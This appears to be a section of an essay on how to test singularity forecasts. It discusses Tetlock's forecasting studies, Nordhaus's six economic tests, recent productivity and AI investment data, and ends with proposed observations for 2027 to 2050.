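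Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports how well the 25-year nuclear forecasts separated the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers from those that didn't. Given one country of each kind, the specialists' forecasts would put them in the right order about 97% of the time, and the generalists' about 89%. The follow-up attributes this partly to gifted forecasters and partly to easy questions, which seems right. In 1997, it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to test a bomb.

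The specialists also had advantages that nobody forecasting a singularity has. They knew what a country needs to build a bomb, and they could compare countries with active weapons programmes to those that had given theirs up. Their success shows that some things can be predicted 25 years ahead, but not that growth or the effects of AI can be.

Older forecasts might have filled the gap, but few of them can be scored. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), the researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for useful records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and most evaluators had no baseline for comparison. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

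Many forecasts were also too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but readers could disagree about whether that counts as a success. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was clear enough to check. It was slightly too high, but it came without a probability or a range, so we can't say whether the error should have surprised the forecaster.

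### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a model predicts a series of events, giving each a 60% chance, and a rival model gives each 40%. Each event that happens favours the first model by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the events are independent, these ratios multiply, so seven in a row favour it by about 17 to 1 and eight by about 26 to 1. If the standard for strong evidence is 20 to 1, the model needs eight correct predictions in a row.

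In practice, the model will need many more than eight forecasts. If its 60% probabilities are right, it will still be wrong 40% of the time, and each failure divides the ratio by 1.5. To pass 20 to 1, it needs eight more successes than failures. On average, five forecasts will give three successes and two failures, a net gain of one, so this takes about 40 forecasts.

Testing forty ten-year forecasts one after another would take 400 years. Forecasting forty countries at once would take ten years, but a worldwide recession could raise unrest in all of them. The forty results might then provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

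Bolder forecasts are much quicker to judge, because one sharp disagreement between the model and its rival provides more evidence than many mild ones. If the model gives an event 90% and its rival gives it 10%, one success favours the model by 9 to 1, and a second raises the odds to 81 to 1.

### Finding an early disagreement

Rival forecasters rarely look for such disagreements on their own, because each side can explain away an awkward result afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rivals design a study together and say in advance how probable they think each result is. In their example, sceptics about long-range forecasting give a 10% chance that the effect of expertise will exceed a certain size, while their opponents give 50%. An effect above that size would favour the opponents by 5 to 1, and the sceptics would have agreed beforehand to change their minds accordingly.

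The same approach could shorten the wait for evidence about a singularity. Forecasts of infinite output in 2047 and of steady growth both imply growth rates for the 2030s, and some conditions for runaway growth may be measurable sooner. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a threshold for runaway growth that researchers could estimate from the expansion of chip factories, electricity supply and other parts of the supply chain, which also limit self-improving AI if they grow too slowly. Crossing the threshold would show only that runaway growth is possible under the framework's assumptions, but failing to approach it would count against an early singularity.

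### Nordhaus's six tests

The best-known tests of this kind come from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he built a model in which rapidly improving computers and software gradually replace labour. He defined a singularity as the point where yearly growth passes 20%, and looked for signs of its approach in American data. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), has a slightly different list of tests.

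His most important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace workers with capital when capital gets cheaper. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, businesses use about 14% more machines per worker, so they spend about 3% more on machines relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only 9% more and spend about 2% less. If machines keep getting cheaper, spending on them comes to dominate the economy in the first case, but in the second it shrinks towards nothing relative to wages, and slow-growing labour limits economic growth.

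Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and capital whose productivity improves by 10% a year. Growth looks fairly normal for decades, but after about 70 years it is too fast to show on his chart. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though innovation never speeds up. Growth accelerates because the part of the economy that improves quickly keeps getting larger.

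| What to measure | Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result for the US | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous | Nothing decisive |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Not rising; 1.3% a year on average, 1949–2014 | About 0.9% a year, 2017–2024, then a faster year |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Little evidence of an effect from AI |
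| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling by 0.2% a year, 2000–2012 | Very large investment by a few companies |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | The same investment should raise it |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising | Not rising | Recent gains concentrated in software |

The elasticity is the most important number in the growth model, but its test has the weakest data. The model behaves completely differently depending on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, and estimates for the whole economy are too close to 1 to show which it is.

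The productivity test is the most direct because the dispute is about whether growth speeds up. It can give a false positive, since productivity could also speed up for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus found no acceleration, so that problem did not arise.

Capital's share of income did rise. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when the share reaches 80%, which would happen in about 2100 at the rate of increase since 2000. But that date assumes the share rises at a constant rate, while in his model capital grows faster and faster, so the share should rise faster too. The date is therefore probably too late if the singularity hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is wrong, the share may never reach 80%.

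The amount of capital per unit of output should also have risen, but it fell slightly. Computers and software became more plentiful, but they were too small a part of all capital to raise the overall ratio. In the table, the information capital used for the next test includes both information-processing equipment and intellectual property, such as software and research. Their combined share of capital doubled between 1960 and 1990 but rose by only one percentage point from then until 2012, and the share of computers themselves declined.

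Productivity outside information technology matters because official statistics may miss improvements in computers. If computers were much better than the statistics showed, airlines and shops that used them should have produced noticeably more from the same measured inputs. Nordhaus also estimated that leaving out free internet services lowered measured growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year, far too little to hide an acceleration.

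In the 2015 version, he tested the prices of capital goods and the growth of wages instead of the elasticity and the productivity of other industries. The prices of capital goods should have fallen ever faster relative to wages, but their decline slowed after 2000, and so did wage growth. He also found that consumers, on the whole, weren't shifting their spending towards the products whose prices fell fastest. Such a shift could speed up growth even without any change in how businesses produce.

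Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near, and offered his tests as an early warning. The six tests overlap, though. A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* reduces them to two kinds of evidence: productivity isn't accelerating, and the rising shares of capital and information technology would take a century or more to matter. The same commenter thinks slow growth tends to persist, which might delay Roodman's explosion by 20–40 years, but doesn't trust Nordhaus's method more than Roodman's, because Nordhaus's relies on short-term data and strong assumptions.

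A singularity could also arrive by a route the tests don't cover. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which production generates data and the data help to automate more work. In its model, output becomes infinite in finite time even when each extra piece of data is less useful than the last and machines wear out. Unlike Nordhaus's model, it doesn't assume that capital's productivity improves at a fixed rate set outside the economy, or that capital easily replaces labour from the start. An elasticity below 1 would therefore be strong evidence against the singularity Nordhaus models but weaker evidence against others.

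### What has changed since

Official US figures show no sign of faster productivity growth up to 2024. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) quotes an index of total factor productivity that rose from 100 in 2017 to 106.8 in 2024. That is about 0.9% a year, below Nordhaus's long-run average of 1.3%.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that businesses are beginning to benefit from years of preparing for AI. Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who points to technology companies that produced more with fewer workers in the third quarter of 2025. He concludes that AI is contributing a lot to productivity growth.

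The Economist is more sceptical in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Only about 13% of working-age adults use generative AI every day. The share of working hours that involve it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made each of those hours 20% more productive, the increase would have raised output by about 0.3%. That gain is useful but too small to double productivity growth from its usual rate of one or two per cent. Either AI raised productivity in those hours by much more than 20%, or most of the improvement had other causes.

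One year of strong productivity growth is weak evidence, because even a boom of more than ten years has proved temporary. In Nordhaus's figures, productivity growth rose from 1990 until the mid-2000s and then fell back.

We can learn little so far from capital's share of income. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) considers one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which its effect is more like that of an industrial revolution. The paper notes that there is still little direct evidence for the second, in either productivity or capital's share.

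Investment has changed the most. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and will probably spend about twice as much in 2026. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. From this they infer that investors expect a boom to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

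This spending is evidence of what companies expect from AI, not of what AI has done. Railway companies also invested heavily in the 1840s before a crash. Nor is the current level of spending enough to pass the test of capital relative to output. If the new equipment lasts five years and spending stays at $760 billion, then after five years all new purchases would replace old equipment and the stock would stop growing. The ratio of capital to output can keep rising only if investment keeps growing faster than output.

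The sixth test still provides little evidence for a singularity. Software producers make up only about 6% of the US economy outside farming, yet they contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity since 2017. For a singularity, productivity growth must also accelerate in the industries that use software.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows all six of Nordhaus's indicators and grades the evidence from each by fixed rules, which makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. The lab also cautions that the signs it tracks are consistent with explosive growth but don't prove it is coming.

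### Faster AI or faster growth?

AI could improve very quickly without speeding up the world economy, so the two need separate tests. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year on average between 1940 and 2012, while productivity growth hardly changed. He explains that "the economy does not run on bits alone", since most production also needs labour, energy and materials.

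Suppose AI makes software companies ten times as productive and changes nothing else. If software is 6% of the economy and people buy the same mix of products as before, the country can make its software with a tenth of the effort and use the rest elsewhere. The result is a one-time rise in total output of about 6%. Spread over ten years, that adds little more than half a percentage point to yearly growth. The gain would be larger if people bought much more software, which is why Nordhaus's tests concentrate on substitution.

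Feedback within AI research needs its own measurement. Suppose the latest doubling of AI's capability took eight months, and the improved systems make research 50% faster. If the next doubling is 30% harder, it will take about seven months and progress will speed up. If it is twice as hard, it will take almost eleven months and progress will slow down, even though AI is doing more of the work. So if a laboratory reports only how much research its AI systems do, it hasn't shown that the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress.

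To measure the feedback, researchers would compare how long similar improvements take before and after laboratories start using AI in the work, adjusting for extra money and computing power. Otherwise, a laboratory that doubled its spending could mistake the effect of the money for self-improvement. Researchers would also need a measure of capability that still works when systems get much better.

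Even if feedback in AI research proved strong, its effect on the wider economy would still need to be tested. If AI systems improved quickly on benchmarks while productivity grew at its ordinary rate, that would suggest the effect is weak or slow. If productivity rose across the economy but growth did not keep accelerating, the outcome would look more like electricity than a singularity.

Forecasts of computing power can also be wrong, apart from any forecast of its economic effects. In 2015 Nordhaus extrapolated the growth of supercomputer speeds and projected that the fastest machine would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second, a high estimate for the human brain, by 2017. No officially ranked machine did so until 2022. An error of five years would be small in a forecast about a century, but this forecast looked only two years ahead.

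### Why the final outcome can't be tested in advance

All these measurements concern steps on the way to a singularity. The probability of a particular final outcome depends on both the chance that growth or AI takes off and the chance of that outcome if it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a take-off and a 30% chance of collapse after one, for a 6% chance of both. If new evidence raises the chance of a take-off to 50%, the chance of both rises to 15%. But the 30% is still the same guess, and only a take-off could provide direct evidence about it.

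Growth figures aren't enough to predict how workers would fare. In Nordhaus's basic model, labour's share of income falls almost to zero, yet wages eventually grow by 200% a year. In his version where computers can fully replace unskilled workers, those workers' wages fall along with the price of computers, while skilled workers become rich. The six tests don't distinguish between these two outcomes.

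Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score fairly, because nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who had correctly given it a high probability. Forecasters who gave it a low probability will therefore always look better.

Nuclear war is a milder example. In 1997, the specialists in Tetlock and colleagues' study put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the generalists put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. We still can't tell which group was closer to the true risk, because 25 years could pass without an attack whether the risk was 5% a year or almost zero.

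Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, instead of the Brier score. If a disaster happens, the Brier score is 0.98 for someone who put its chance at 1% and 0.81 for someone who said 10%, a small difference between very different warnings. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, and anyone who said 0% receives an infinite penalty. This encourages people to take small chances seriously, but we would still need more cases to find out whether their probabilities are right.

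Researchers can still test intermediate steps towards a good or bad outcome. They can check whether wages keep up with output, whether unrest rises where Turchin's indicator is high, and whether people can still correct AI systems as those systems become more capable. Good results on all of these would be reassuring, but they would come from systems weaker than the ones that matter most.

### Observations for 2027–2050

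The thresholds in the table are proposals based on past growth rather than established standards. World output has never grown by much more than 5% a year over a whole decade, so faster growth over that long would be new. Most of the observations cover ten years or more because the productivity boom that began in the 1990s faded.

| Observation | Renewed acceleration | Steady growth | Long-wave crash and recovery | Collapse |
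|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2031: average yearly growth of world output since 2026 | Above 5% | 2–4% | Below 2% if the crash has come | Below −3% |
| End of 2035: change in capital's share of US income since 2025 | Up by more than 10 points | Up or down by less than 5 points | A fall after the crash, then a recovery | No clear prediction |
| End of 2036: average US total factor productivity growth since 2026 | Above 2.5%, and faster in the second half | 0.5–1.5% | Weak until after the crash | Below zero |
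| End of 2040: US share prices | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | A fall of more than 40%, led by AI companies | A fall of more than 40%, with no recovery within ten years |
| End of 2050: world output compared with 2026 | More than 4 times as large | 1.6–2.6 times as large | 1.6–2.6 times as large, with faster growth in the ten years after the crash than in the ten before | Below the 2026 level, after at least ten years a quarter below its peak |

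To use the table, each side has to add its own probabilities before the dates arrive. Suppose believers in acceleration give a 50% chance that growth will average more than 5% up to 2031, and believers in steady growth give it 2%. Growth above 5% would then favour acceleration by 25 to 1, enough on its own to pass the 20 to 1 standard. Growth of 5% or less would be much weaker evidence, favouring steady growth by only about 2 to 1, because believers in acceleration also gave that result a 50% chance.

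Fast productivity growth would also raise output, so the rows aren't independent, and their ratios can't be multiplied as if they were. Results between the ranges, such as growth of 4.5%, should count for little either way.

A crash and a collapse would look alike at first. They differ in whether output recovers. The table allows ten years for recovery, so a decline that began after 2040 could not yet be classified in 2050.
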